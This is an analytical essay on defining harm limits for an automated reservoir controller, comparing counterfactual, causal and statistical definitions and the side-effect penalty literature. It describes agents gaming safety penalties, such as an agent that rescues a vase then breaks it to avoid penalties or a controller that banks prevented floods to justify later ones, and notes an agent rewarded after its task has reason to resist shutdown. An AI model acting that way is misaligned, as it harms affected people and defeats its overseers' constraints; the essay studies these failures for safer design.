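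Neil Feit suggests that several events can harm a person together even if none of them does so alone. The family would have stayed dry if neither the release nor the river's rise had happened, so on his view the two jointly harmed them. *Plural harm* gives general reasons to doubt that this solves the problem. Even if it did, it wouldn't help with a safety limit, because the controller is responsible only for the release, which would still count as harmless.

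Daniel Immerman's "worse than nothing" account of harm resembles a comparison with no-op. It gives the intuitive answer when the agent would otherwise have done something worse. In an example from Alastair Norcross, an angry man uses anger-management techniques and chokes his victim instead of dismembering him. If he had done nothing, the victim would have been unhurt, so the choking counts as harm. Under a no-op baseline, a controller likewise gets no credit for choosing a small release over a larger one. But the baseline doesn't help when the other threat is a river, because the river will flood the house if the controller does nothing. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that Immerman's account also fails when an agent performs several actions at once.

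Eli Pitcovski bases harm on explanation instead. In *Pitcovski’s explanation-based account of harm*, Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024) ask whether an event can explain the absence of a good state only if that state would have obtained without the event. They argue that either answer causes problems. If the answer is yes, the release can't explain why a house that would have flooded anyway isn't dry, and pre-emption is as much of a problem as before.

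The comparative approach has survived these disputes. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a paper in which Adam Wingårdh calls counterfactual accounts dominant and thinks objections based on special cases have limited force.

### Two formal definitions applied to the flood

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action that the designer chooses. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how well off the person is, and define harm as the expected shortfall from what she would have had under the default:

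harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

Let a dry house have utility 1 and a flooded house 0, and let the default be leaving the gates alone. After the release, the utility is 0. It would also be 0 under the default, because the river would flood the house at noon, so the harm is zero.

They also define a path-specific version, which includes only some of the ways an action affects the outcome. Opening the gate floods the house directly. It also prevents the river from flooding a dry house, because the house is already wet by noon. To measure the direct harm, the designer replays the morning with the gate shut but keeps the variable "the river floods a dry house" at its actual value, "no". The house stays dry in this artificial replay, so the direct harm is 1.

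The controller that leaves the gates alone does zero harm whichever paths the designer includes, because its action is the default. If the default were instead the standard practice of closing the gates before storms, and closing them would have kept the house dry, the harm would be 1. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction with an example in which someone who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs merely fails to benefit him, while a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for harms the customer.

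The designer still has to decide which paths to include, because the causal model can't settle it. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who steals $1, which stops a better thief from stealing $2, with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have identical causal models, but intuitively the thief harms his victim and the shooter doesn't. They therefore use direct harm for the theft and total harm, which includes every path, for the shooting. A release made to generate electricity seems closer to the theft, while one made to prevent a worse flood seems closer to the shooting.

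Beckers and colleagues require that the action actually caused the outcome. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- her utility is below a default level, which depends on the context;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation changes the action while holding some other variables at their actual values. The action was a cause if any choice of variables to hold leads to the better outcome. If "the river floods a dry house" is held at its actual value, "no", the house stays dry when the gate stays shut. With a dry house as the default, the release therefore harmed the family. This result depends on including that variable in the model. If the model contains only "the gate opens", "the river rises" and "the house floods", the house still floods when the gate stays shut and the river's rise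 is held fixed, so the release doesn't count as a cause.

The controller that leaves the gates alone does no harm if no gate setting would have kept the house dry. If closing the gates would have kept it dry, leaving them alone caused the flood and counts as harm. The designer could avoid counting this as harm by lowering the default to a flooded house, but then the release wouldn't count as harm either. The default level applies to outcomes, so it can't distinguish between two controllers that both leave the family with a flooded house.

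Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection. In their example, Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve robs Bob, who would have been safe if he had been holding one. If the default is high enough for the robbery to count as harm, Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her clubs.

The definition gives a stranger result if the noon flood comes from the reservoir itself. Suppose opening the gate prevents an overflow, but the released water floods the house instead. If the controller leaves the gate shut, no release floods the house. The causal test can hold that fact fixed while supposing that the gate is open. Neither an overflow nor a release then floods the house, so leaving the gate shut counts as a cause of the flood.

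Beckers and colleagues illustrate this problem with an officer who commands two soldiers. One soldier is a spy who always does the opposite of the officer's order, so one of the two will shoot the victim whatever the order is. Beckers and colleagues set the problem aside because it affects theories of causation in general. Richens and colleagues conclude from a similar case that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

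| Test | Gates left alone, river floods the house at noon | Release floods the house at eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | counts | counts |
| Difference or ratio bound | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| Total harm against a no-op default | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| Direct harm against a no-op default | doesn't count | counts |
| Actual causation, no way to keep the house dry | doesn't count | counts |
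| Actual causation, closing the gates would have kept it dry | counts | counts |

The last two rows assume that the default is a dry house.

The definitions also give different amounts of harm. In the medical example of two treatments with equal death rates, Richens and colleagues find that treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and treatment 1 harms nobody. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) find that treatment 2 harms 20% and treatment 1 harms 16%. They count every death under treatment 2, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 also kills 20% of patients, but they count only the four-fifths of those who would have survived treatment 2.

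By the same method, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46% of patients, since half would die and at least one of the treatments would have cured 92% of those. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This is a serious fault in medicine, but for a controller it has the advantage that doing nothing always complies with the limit. Their definition doesn't guarantee this when the system could have helped.

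Their definition can also take a long time to apply, because the time needed to decide whether an action caused harm probably grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. They expect this to matter little in practice because many useful models are small, but a model of a year at the reservoir with three variables a day has 1,095 variables.

### Naming the cause in the harm event

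A designer can avoid both definitions by changing the harm event from "the house floods within a year" to "a gate release floods the house within a year". The probability of harm under the policy, p_π, is then zero for the controller that leaves the gates alone and 0.10 for the one that opens a gate in every storm. No gate moves under no-op, so p_0 is zero. As with the person on the riverbed, the difference bound becomes a cap, p_π ≤ 0.01, and the ratio bound becomes a ban, p_π = 0. Both bounds now rule out the controller that opens the gate and allow the one that doesn't. The software needs to estimate only p_π, provided that the model labels which floods come from releases.

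Under the new event, preventing harm does not offset causing it. Suppose a controller in the middle valley releases water before each big storm and so reduces the expected number of flooded households from 100 a year to 20. The releases flood those 20, all of which would have flooded in the storm anyway, so 80 households are better off and none are worse off. The controller still breaks the limit because the releases flood 2% of households. Leaving the gates alone would comply, even though 100 households would flood.

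It may also be unclear whether a release flooded a house. Suppose the house floods when the river passes 3.0 metres. If the side stream alone would raise the river to 2.9 metres and a release adds 0.2, the release made the difference. If the stream alone would raise it to 3.1 metres, the house would have flooded anyway, even though some of the floodwater came through the gate. Counting only releases that change whether the house floods that year means comparing with no-op again, so the problem of pre-emption returns. But if any water from the gate counts, the controller would be held responsible for almost every flood below the dam.

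The event also leaves out other ways of causing a flood. A controller could close a gate that would have stayed partly open under no-op, so that the reservoir fills and overflows. The harm would count as zero because no release caused the flood. The designer has to list every way the controller could flood a house, and she may miss one.

### Adding timing or severity

Another repair is to apply the relative limit at every moment of the year, so that an early flood counts even if a later one was coming. Let p(t) be the probability that the house has flooded by time t. The difference bound becomes:

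p_π(t) − p_0(t) ≤ ε, for every t

On the morning of the storm, this counts the release as harmful, because by half past eleven the house has certainly flooded under the controller and certainly hasn't under no-op. Beckers and colleagues mention time-stamped variables as another way to handle pre-emption in their own definition.

But if the software calculates these probabilities at the start of the year, the timing of the storms is still unknown. Suppose the baseline risk of 0.10 is spread evenly over the year's 8,760 hours. Bringing every flood forward by an hour raises p(t) by only about 0.000011, far less than ε. The difference bound would allow floods to come up to about 36 days early. The ratio bound would rule out an hour's advance only during the first ten hours of the year, when p_0(t) is still tiny. To rule out the release, the software has to repeat the calculation during the storm,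 starting from the conditions at ten o'clock.

Checking during the storm can be too strict, because a flood that comes one minute early then counts as a whole new flood. The designer could allow a grace period, g:

p_π(t) ≤ p_0(t + g) + ε

The release at eleven passes with a two-hour grace period but fails with a half-hour one. The right length depends on what people could do with the extra time. A family that needs an hour to evacuate has good reason to object to a two-hour grace period.

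A release can change how bad a flood is without changing whether it happens. Suppose the river alone would put half a metre of water in the house, and with the release the water reaches a metre and a half. The event "the house floods" happens either way, but "the water in the house passes one metre" happens only with the release, so a designer can set a separate relative limit for each depth. These limits also allow a release that causes a shallow flood in order to prevent a deep one, because the probability of a deep flood falls and the probability of any flood stays the same. A ban on floods from gate releases would forbid that release.

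Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar choice by a self-driving car. The car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because hitting a stationary car ahead would have injured him more severely. On their definition, the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, since strict harm requires that the alternative would have left him at least as well off. Bob argues that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes his injury a strict harm. At the reservoir, limits for separate depths also fail to account for better options, because they compare the release only with doing nothing. A controller could cause a shallow flood and still comply, even if a smaller, earlier release would have kept the house dry.

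Each depth needs its own ε or ρ, and deep floods are rare, so testing those limits can take many more simulated years. Limits on depth also don't rule out the original release, because the water is no deeper at eleven than it would have been at noon.

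## Can harm to some people be cancelled by benefit to others?

Suppose the river divides into two branches below the dam, with 500 of the valley's 1,000 households along each, and the controller decides how much water goes down each branch. In the middle valley, where p_0 is 0.10, 100 households would flood in a year under no-op. The controller redirects the storm water, so those 100 households stay dry and 100 others flood instead. The probability of harm is still 0.10, so the difference is zero, both ratios are one, and the controller meets every relative limit.

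### How rescues offset new harm

Let A be the share of households that flood under both policies. The other households that flood under the controller are newly harmed (H), and the others that would flood under no-op are rescued (B):

p_π = A + H

p_0 = A + B

p_π − p_0 = H − B

The difference bound therefore limits only the newly harmed share minus the rescued share. The same substitution gives the amount of new harm that each of the other limits allows. In this table, D is the share of households that stay dry under both policies, and the last two columns give the largest number of newly flooded households each limit allows in the middle valley.

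| Limit | Condition on H | If the controller rescues nobody | If it rescues all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | H ≤ δ − A | no policy complies | 10 |
| Difference bound | H ≤ B + ε | 10 | 110 |
| Ratio bound | H ≤ ρB + (ρ − 1)A | 10 | 110 |
| Survival-ratio bound | H ≤ (B + ηD)/(1 − η) | 9 | 109 |

Under each of the three relative limits, every rescue allows the controller to flood one new household. With the ratio bound, for example, a rescue adds 1.1 households to the allowance by raising B and subtracts 0.1 by lowering A. The cap depends only on the total number of households flooded, so a controller complies whether it rescues all 100 households and floods ten new ones or rescues 90 and floods no new ones.

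A controller can offset new harm only by rescuing people who would otherwise have been harmed, so it can offset little when the baseline is low. In the safest valley, rescues can offset the flooding of at most a tenth of a household a year. In the most dangerous valley, the difference bound lets the controller flood all 100 households that would have stayed dry, as long as it saves at least 90 that would have flooded.

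Beckers and colleagues give a well-known kind of case in which offsetting seems plainly wrong. Billy, who is healthy, is walking past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ to survive. Killing him for his organs would save all five. If the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. Taking them harms one person (H = 1) and benefits five (B = 5), so a limit on H − B permits the operation.

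A treatment can also have the same average effect in two groups of patients while harming people in only one of them. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a drug helps 80% of one group and harms the other 20%. In a second group, it helps 60% and has no effect on the rest. The net benefit is 60% in both groups.

### How large could the newly harmed share be?

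A designer who knows only p_π and p_0 can work out a range for H. Newly harmed households flood under the policy, so H is at most p_π. They would have stayed dry under no-op, so H is also at most 1 − p_0. And since neither H nor B can be negative, H is at least zero and at least p_π − p_0:

max(0, p_π − p_0) ≤ H ≤ min(p_π, 1 − p_0)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They are sharp, meaning they can't be tightened without further information. They give very different ranges in the three valleys for a controller exactly at the difference bound's ceiling.

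| Baseline harm, p_0 | Policy harm, p_π | Fewest newly flooded households | Most newly flooded households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 10 | 100 |

As in the medical example of two treatments with equal death rates, a trial can't narrow the range, however long it runs, because it measures each policy's rate separately. Wu and colleagues point out that assigning the policies at random doesn't help, because it doesn't show how a person's outcome under one policy relates to their outcome under the other.

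One way to narrow the range is to assume something about the correlation, r, between a household's outcomes under the two policies. In the terms used here, the formula from Wu and colleagues is:

H = (1 − p_0)·p_π − r·√[p_0(1 − p_0)·p_π(1 − p_π)]

They think practitioners can often say at least that the correlation r is positive. In medicine, for example, a patient in poor health tends to do worse with or without treatment. At the reservoir, houses on low ground are at risk whatever the gates do. But if both flood rates are 0.10, the formula becomes H = 0.09(1 − r), so assuming that r is positive lowers the largest possible H only from 0.10 to 0.09. To show that H is below 0.01, the designer would need r to be at least 0.89. The assumption could also be false, since a controller that moves water from one branch to the other could make r negative.

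The formula can reveal harm as well as rule it out. Suppose a controller reduces flooding from 0.10 to 0.05, and the designer has good reason to think that r is no more than 0.2. Then H is at least 0.032, so the controller floods at least 32 households a year that would otherwise have stayed dry, even though total flooding has fallen by half. Without the assumption about r, the lower bound would be zero, as it always is when a policy reduces harm on average.

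Knowing where the floods happen usually helps more. Wu and colleagues calculate the range for each subgroup and then average the results. Suppose the two branches have the following flood records.

| Area | Floods under no-op | Floods under the controller | Fewest newly flooded | Most newly flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West branch | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| East branch | 10 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Valley, adding the branches | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
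| Valley, ignoring the branches | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The records for each branch show that the controller newly floods at least 80 households, even though the valley's totals are compatible with it harming nobody.

### Limits on the newly harmed share

If the objection is to harming people who would have been safe, limiting H addresses it directly. Nathan Kallus studied H in 2022 under the name "fraction negatively affected". A limit of H ≤ 0.01 would rule out the controller that saves one set of 100 households from flooding but floods another 100. It would also rule out a controller that rescues 80 households and newly floods 11, although total flooding would fall from 100 households to 31.

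Such a limit is also hard to verify. If the designer knows only the flood rates and makes no further assumptions, H could be as large as the smaller of p_π and 1 − p_0. To prove that H is at most 0.01 for a controller that moves the gates, the designer therefore has to show that p_π meets an absolute cap of 0.01, unless the baseline p_0 is at least 0.99. Leaving the gates alone always complies, because H is then zero by definition.

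Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept an extra assumption so that software can trade harm against benefit. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise its total score, here using records of past decisions. They subtract a penalty from the score for each action, equal to a chosen weight multiplied by the action's harm rate, which is the probability that a person does worse under that action than under a reference action. They also describe a version that maximises the total outcome while keeping the total harm rate below a limit, and show that for every penalty weight there is a limit that leads to the same policy.

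One example of the trade-off has four patients who can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but each time it leaves half the patients worse off than medication would, so the average harm rate is 1/2. Using surgery only the first time reduces the total outcome to 29 and the harm rate to 1/4. The second round of surgery raises the total by one point because the patients it helps gain more than the two it harms lose.

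Li and colleagues estimate harm rates from data using a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen correlation. Nobody can estimate the correlation from the records, so they recommend trying several values. The harm rate can change greatly with the value chosen. Suppose surgery scores one point higher than medication on average, and scores under each treatment have a standard deviation of one point. In their main version of the formula, the harm rate is 31% if the correlation is −1, 24% if it is 0, 16% if it is 0.5 and zero if it is 1.

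In simulations with 1,000 people and 20 time steps, the learning method with a penalty for harm caused less harm than the same method without the penalty, the policy that had generated the data, and random choice. It had the second-highest total outcome, and in one of the two settings it was only slightly behind the method without the penalty.

They then applied it to HIV treatment, using a dataset of 8,916 synthetic patients with monthly records over five years, although the paper calls this a real-world application. The policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With the penalty, the average outcome was between 4.90 and 5.70 and the harm rate between 0.065 and 0.130, depending on the penalty weight and the assumed correlation. The penalty therefore reduced the harm rate by between half and three-quarters and the average outcome by 6% to 19%.

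These harm rates are estimates that rely on the same copula. For the policy that ignored harm, the paper also reports the same rate, 0.268, at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, although the formula makes the harm rate depend on the correlation. The HIV results are therefore weak evidence that the method works whatever the true correlation is.

### The case for comparing averages

Some statisticians think a decision should depend only on average outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, compare two definitions of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs if anyone would have been better off under the standard treatment, so its probability is H. Interventionist harm occurs if the new treatment has a lower expected utility than the standard one. Sawant and Stensrud prefer the interventionist definition, partly because a trial can measure each treatment's average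 outcome without any assumption about how a person's outcomes under the two treatments are related.

Their main argument is that minimising counterfactual harm can lead a doctor from one option to another and eventually back to the first. They imagine three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, a dormant infection that can later become active, with six possible outcomes, numbered here from worst (1) to best (6).

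| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose the doctor switches whenever a new treatment would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment and the rest worse off, so she switches to them. Weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones, so she switches again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so two switches that each satisfied her rule have left most patients worse off than if she had not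 treated them.

The circle arises because this rule counts people and ignores how much each gains or loses. Moving from death to drug-resistant tuberculosis counts the same as avoiding some nausea. Expected utility accounts for the size of each change, and it can't produce a circle because it gives each treatment a single number. If the utilities are the numbers 1 to 6, all three treatments score 3.5.

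The ranking then depends on the utilities. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics come first, weak antibiotics second and no treatment last. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that a suitable choice of utilities can produce any order, so expected utility guarantees consistency but doesn't settle which treatment is best.

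Another argument for averages is that, as Sawant and Stensrud note, nobody can tell before treatment which patients it will harm. If every household in the valley has a 10% chance of flooding with or without the controller, and nobody can predict which houses the controller will flood, no household has a reason before the storm to prefer no-op. This argument doesn't cover the controller that redirects water to the east branch, because households there can see that their risk has risen from 2% to 18%.

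### Replies to the circle argument

Sawant and Stensrud say that the circle doesn't occur when there are only two outcomes, so it doesn't affect a limit on a yes-or-no event such as flooding. With two outcomes, a new policy rescues at least as many people as it harms exactly when it doesn't raise the flood rate, and comparing policies by flood rate can't produce a circle. The circle could return if the designer distinguished shallow floods from deep ones and counted how many households were worse off.

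Even with several outcomes, the circle requires a baseline that changes at each step. If the baseline is always no treatment, strong antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients and weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6, so strong antibiotics clearly harm fewer. A limit on H that always compares the controller with no-op also has a fixed baseline. The problem would affect a designer who compared each new controller with the last one she approved.

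Measuring the size of the harm also makes it possible to give harm extra weight without going in a circle. Suppose a doctor switches only if the expected gains are at least (1 + λ) times the expected losses, where λ is positive. Any switch that changes outcomes must then raise expected utility, so a series of switches can never return to its starting point. Richens and colleagues also measure harm by the size of the loss, but they always compare with a fixed default action.

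Alastair Norcross described a different circle. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people accept such a risk when they drive to buy painkillers. But exposing a city of five million to poisonous gas that poses the same risk to each person seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues answer that people treat the risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the risk from the gas, so the two cases involve different perceived harms. This reply doesn't help with the tuberculosis example, which doesn't depend on misjudged probabilities.

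For yes-or-no outcomes, the dispute is therefore about how much weight new harm should have. In a debate about personalised medicine, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend treating whenever the average effect is positive, which means whenever B exceeds H. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want doctors to consider H as well. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, write this as a rule to treat only if B > (1 + λ)H. For the reservoir, that is the same as:

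H < (p_0 − p_π)/λ

With λ = 2, the controller must rescue more than three households for each one it newly floods. It may rescue 80 and flood 11, but it may not rescue 100 and flood 100. The rule still allows benefits to some people to offset harm to others. It would permit killing Billy to save five patients, since five is more than three. Raising λ to 4 would forbid this but would still permit killing him to save six.

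### When outcomes stay random for each individual

Dawid and Senn also object that H is usually too uncertain for such a rule to be useful. Watson and Beckers reply that a doctor needs only an upper bound on H that is low enough to justify treatment, not its exact value. They set aside the separate ethical objection to using "no treatment" as the default.

In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. The average benefit is 28 percentage points, so with λ = 2 the doctor needs H to be below 14%. The trial alone shows only that H is at most 21%. Records of patients who chose for themselves can tighten this bound, because people who choose treatment may differ from those who refuse it. Of the 70% who chose treatment, 40% would recover with it and 10% without it. Of the 30% who refused, 70% would recover with it and 47% without it. Calculating the upper bound for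 each group and taking the weighted average gives 16%, which is still above the 14% limit.

Watson and Beckers get an upper bound on H below 14% by assuming that treatment never reduces anyone's chance of recovery. They use models in which an individual's outcome can remain random even after everything that influences it is fixed. In a deterministic model, the assumption would mean that treatment never worsens anyone's outcome, so H would be zero. In their models H can still be positive, but in this example it is at most 11.5%, so the rule allows treatment.

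H is positive in such models because the two outcomes are independent. If a house has probability a of flooding under the controller and b under no-op, its probability of being newly harmed is a(1 − b), which is 0.09 when a and b are both 0.10. A controller that moves a gate by one centimetre and changes nobody's risk would therefore have an H of 0.09 in the middle valley, nine times the limit of 0.01. Watson and Beckers make a similar point about treatments that have no effect, and suggest using the harm rate of such a treatment as a guide when choosing λ.

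ARIA's 2024 formula avoids this by fixing all the unknowns with a single draw before running both policies. That makes sense for rain, because moving a gate doesn't change the weather. It is harder to justify for events that depend on tiny changes in timing, such as road accidents. A designer who limits H therefore has to decide which random events stay the same when the policy changes. Watson and Beckers prove that if she assumes nothing beyond the measured flood rates, the possible range for H is the same under deterministic and random models.

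The assumption that a policy never raises anyone's risk also helps less when harm is uncommon. By their formula, the assumption halves the upper bound on H at best. For a controller that reduces flooding from 0.10 to 0.05, it lowers the bound only from 0.050 to about 0.047.

### Separate limits for each group or place

A designer can prevent much of the offsetting without estimating H at all, by applying an ordinary limit to each part of the valley. For the difference bound, this means:

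p_π − p_0 ≤ ε, for each group separately

If each group has its own bound, rescues in one group can't offset new harm in another. With ε = 0.01, each branch of 500 households may have up to five more floods than under no-op. The controller that redirects the water adds 80 floods on the east branch, so it fails even though the valley's total is unchanged. If every group meets its own difference or ratio bound, the valley as a whole does too. Doing nothing always meets these bounds.

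These limits allow useful trade-offs. A controller could reduce flooding on the west branch from 90 households a year to 50 while raising it on the east branch from 10 to 15. Total flooding would fall from 100 households to 65. A larger diversion would reduce west-branch flooding to 10 households but raise east-branch flooding to 40. The limit for the whole valley would allow this, since the total would fall to 50. Separate limits forbid it, so protecting the east branch means that 15 more households flood each year across the valley.

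The form of the limit affects how many extra floods each branch can have. A ratio bound of 1.1 allows nine on the west branch, where the baseline is high, and one on the east branch. The difference bound allows five on each. Separate absolute caps of 0.01 would limit each branch to five floods in total, so the controller couldn't concentrate the valley's whole allowance of ten on one branch.

The result also depends on how the designer groups the houses. If the groups are odd and even street numbers, each could contain equal numbers of winners and losers, and the controller that harms 100 households instead of 100 others would pass. The designer should therefore group houses by differences in exposure, such as branch, height and distance from the river, and fix the groups before seeing the results.

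Testing takes more work, though not in proportion to the number of groups, because one simulated year can provide data for all of them. By the formula used for the safest valley, detecting a breach at the difference bound's ceiling takes about 14,700 runs per policy for the valley as a whole, 3,800 for the east branch and 23,700 for the west branch. False alarms also become common with many groups. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, a controller that adds no risk anywhere would fail at least one of 20 independent tests about 64% of the time. Lowering each test's rate to 0.25% keeps the overall rate at about 5% but requires about 1.9 times as many runs.

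Beckers and colleagues propose a penalty instead of separate limits. Their method sums the harm to all individuals, then adds a fixed penalty if the average harm in any predefined group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. A group can be as small as one person, which would protect Billy. But because the test compares each group with the average, a policy that also harms everyone else could avoid the penalty. Suppose a controller newly floods 80 households on the east branch. If the penalty is equivalent to more than 80 floods, the method would rank this controller below one that newly floods 80 households on each branch. A separate difference bound for each branch avoids this fault because it compares each branch with its own baseline.

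The smallest possible group is a single household. A difference bound on each household's risk would stop the controller from making one family's home much more dangerous to protect another's. With ε = 0, the bound becomes Watson and Beckers's assumption that the policy never raises anyone's chance of harm. A house could still flood in different storms than it would under no-op, so H could be large even if every household's yearly risk stayed the same. This kind of new harm is much easier to defend than moving the flood from one branch to the other, because no family's risk has risen.

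## Does the limit invite offsetting or drift over time?

A system can also offset its own earlier effects, for example by preventing floods in spring and causing others in autumn. Whether a relative limit allows this depends on whether the system is compared with never having acted at all (a whole-run baseline) or each action is compared with doing nothing from that moment on (a stepwise baseline).

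### The vase on the conveyor belt

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested both baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end. A simulated agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and leave it off.

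At every step, the agent also pays a penalty for its side effects:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline state

The number β sets how much the penalty matters, and the experiments used the β that worked best for each version of the penalty. They compared three baseline states: the state at the start of the episode, the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted, and the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. They combined each baseline with eight measures of deviation, most based on how hard it is to get from one state to another.

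Without any penalty, the agent nearly always rescued the vase and left it alone, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is a broken vase. When the penalty used the whole-run baseline, it caused the breakage under five of the eight measures, because the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back.

This happens because the vase would break if the agent never acted. After the rescue, the intact vase is a deviation from that outcome, so the agent receives a penalty at every remaining step. Putting the vase back stops the penalty, and the agent has already collected its reward.

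Two of the other measures prevented offsetting because they did not count changes that the agent could still reverse. An agent that has rescued a vase can always break it later, so the rescue did not count and left nothing to offset. The last measure prevented offsetting only some of the time.

With the starting-state baseline, the agent never broke the vase, but it failed in a world where the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Under most measures, it took the sushi away, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state. The stepwise baseline passed both tests. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so undoing the action later doesn't reduce the penalty. The test worlds were tiny, and the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call the results a proof of concept.

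### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a good system should offset some of its effects. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house, so it should close the door behind it.

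A stepwise penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. With a whole-run baseline, the agent has a reason to close the door, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the whole-run baseline is better for avoiding delayed side effects. They suggested rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, to stop it from undoing the task. For example, an agent rewarded for each moment the vase is intact has no reason to put it back on the belt.

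Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found three problems with this solution. A reward large enough to prevent unwanted offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage in the states it is rewarded for maintaining. Many tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggested using a causal graph to stop the agent from undoing the consequences of its goal while letting it undo everything else. This requires the graph and a task with a definite goal, and they called offsetting an unsolved problem.

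Later work still uses the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the estimated value of an action with the value of doing nothing in the same state, and penalises only negative effects. This is closer to a limit on harm than the 2018 penalties that counted any change.

### Why a harm limit gives no reason to undo a rescue

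The vase result doesn't carry over directly to the difference and ratio bounds, which count only increases in harm. If a controller in the middle valley reduces the probability of flooding from 0.10 to 0.04, the difference is −0.06 and the ratio is 0.4. Both limits are then met with more room than if the controller had done nothing, so flooding the houses it has saved wouldn't help it meet them.

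A limit on deviation in either direction would behave more like the vase penalty. If p_π had to stay within 0.01 of p_0, a controller in the middle valley would have to keep the number of flooded households between 90 and 110 a year. Even if it could easily reduce that number to 40, it would have to let at least 50 more households flood.

The vase penalty also compares one actual state with one imagined state, whereas these bounds compare probabilities. Lindner and colleagues, following Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, see this as an advantage of the bounds. In a chaotic environment, any action makes the world differ in detail from the world without it, so a penalty on those differences discourages all action. Averaging over the weather and other outside influences removes most of this effect.

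But averaging also allows offsetting. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent neither to prevent those accidents nor to break the vase in the other 90% of cases. An agent that prevented every accident but broke the vase itself equally often would leave the overall probability of a broken vase unchanged. Similarly, a controller could prevent all the floods in stormy years, cause as many in dry years, and still meet every relative limit.

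### Banking prevented harm

The relative limits give no reason to undo a rescue, but a whole-run baseline allows banking, in which the controller uses the benefit of the rescue to offset harm it causes later.

Suppose that the controller in the middle valley lowers the reservoir before the spring storms. If it then did nothing for the rest of the year, the probability of flooding would be 0.04 instead of 0.10. The difference bound still allows 0.11 for the whole year, so the remaining allowance is:

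0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07

In autumn, the controller may therefore keep the reservoir dangerously full to sell more electricity, and flood another 70 households. If it had not prevented flooding in spring, it could have flooded only ten more. The ratio bound also allows 70, and the survival-ratio bound allows 69.

The limit doesn't require the controller to use this allowance, but the controller's objective may. A controller whose objective rewards a fuller reservoir will use whatever allowance it has accumulated. It will also value preventing harm partly because doing so adds to the allowance, so any improvement in the limits' safety margin may be temporary.

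Longer periods make banking worse. Over ten years, a house in the middle valley has about a 65% chance of flooding under no-op. If the difference bound covers the whole decade, a controller that prevents every flood for nine years is allowed to flood about 661 of the 1,000 households in the tenth.

Banking is partly justified because people in the valley end the year with almost the same risk as they would have had without the controller. It can also allow useful projects, such as a repair that adds some risk in autumn after the controller has prevented much more in spring. However, once the spring storms have passed, the households are safe from them whatever the controller does next. The autumn floods are new damage, which the controller chose to cause when it could have stopped at 40 flooded households instead of 110.

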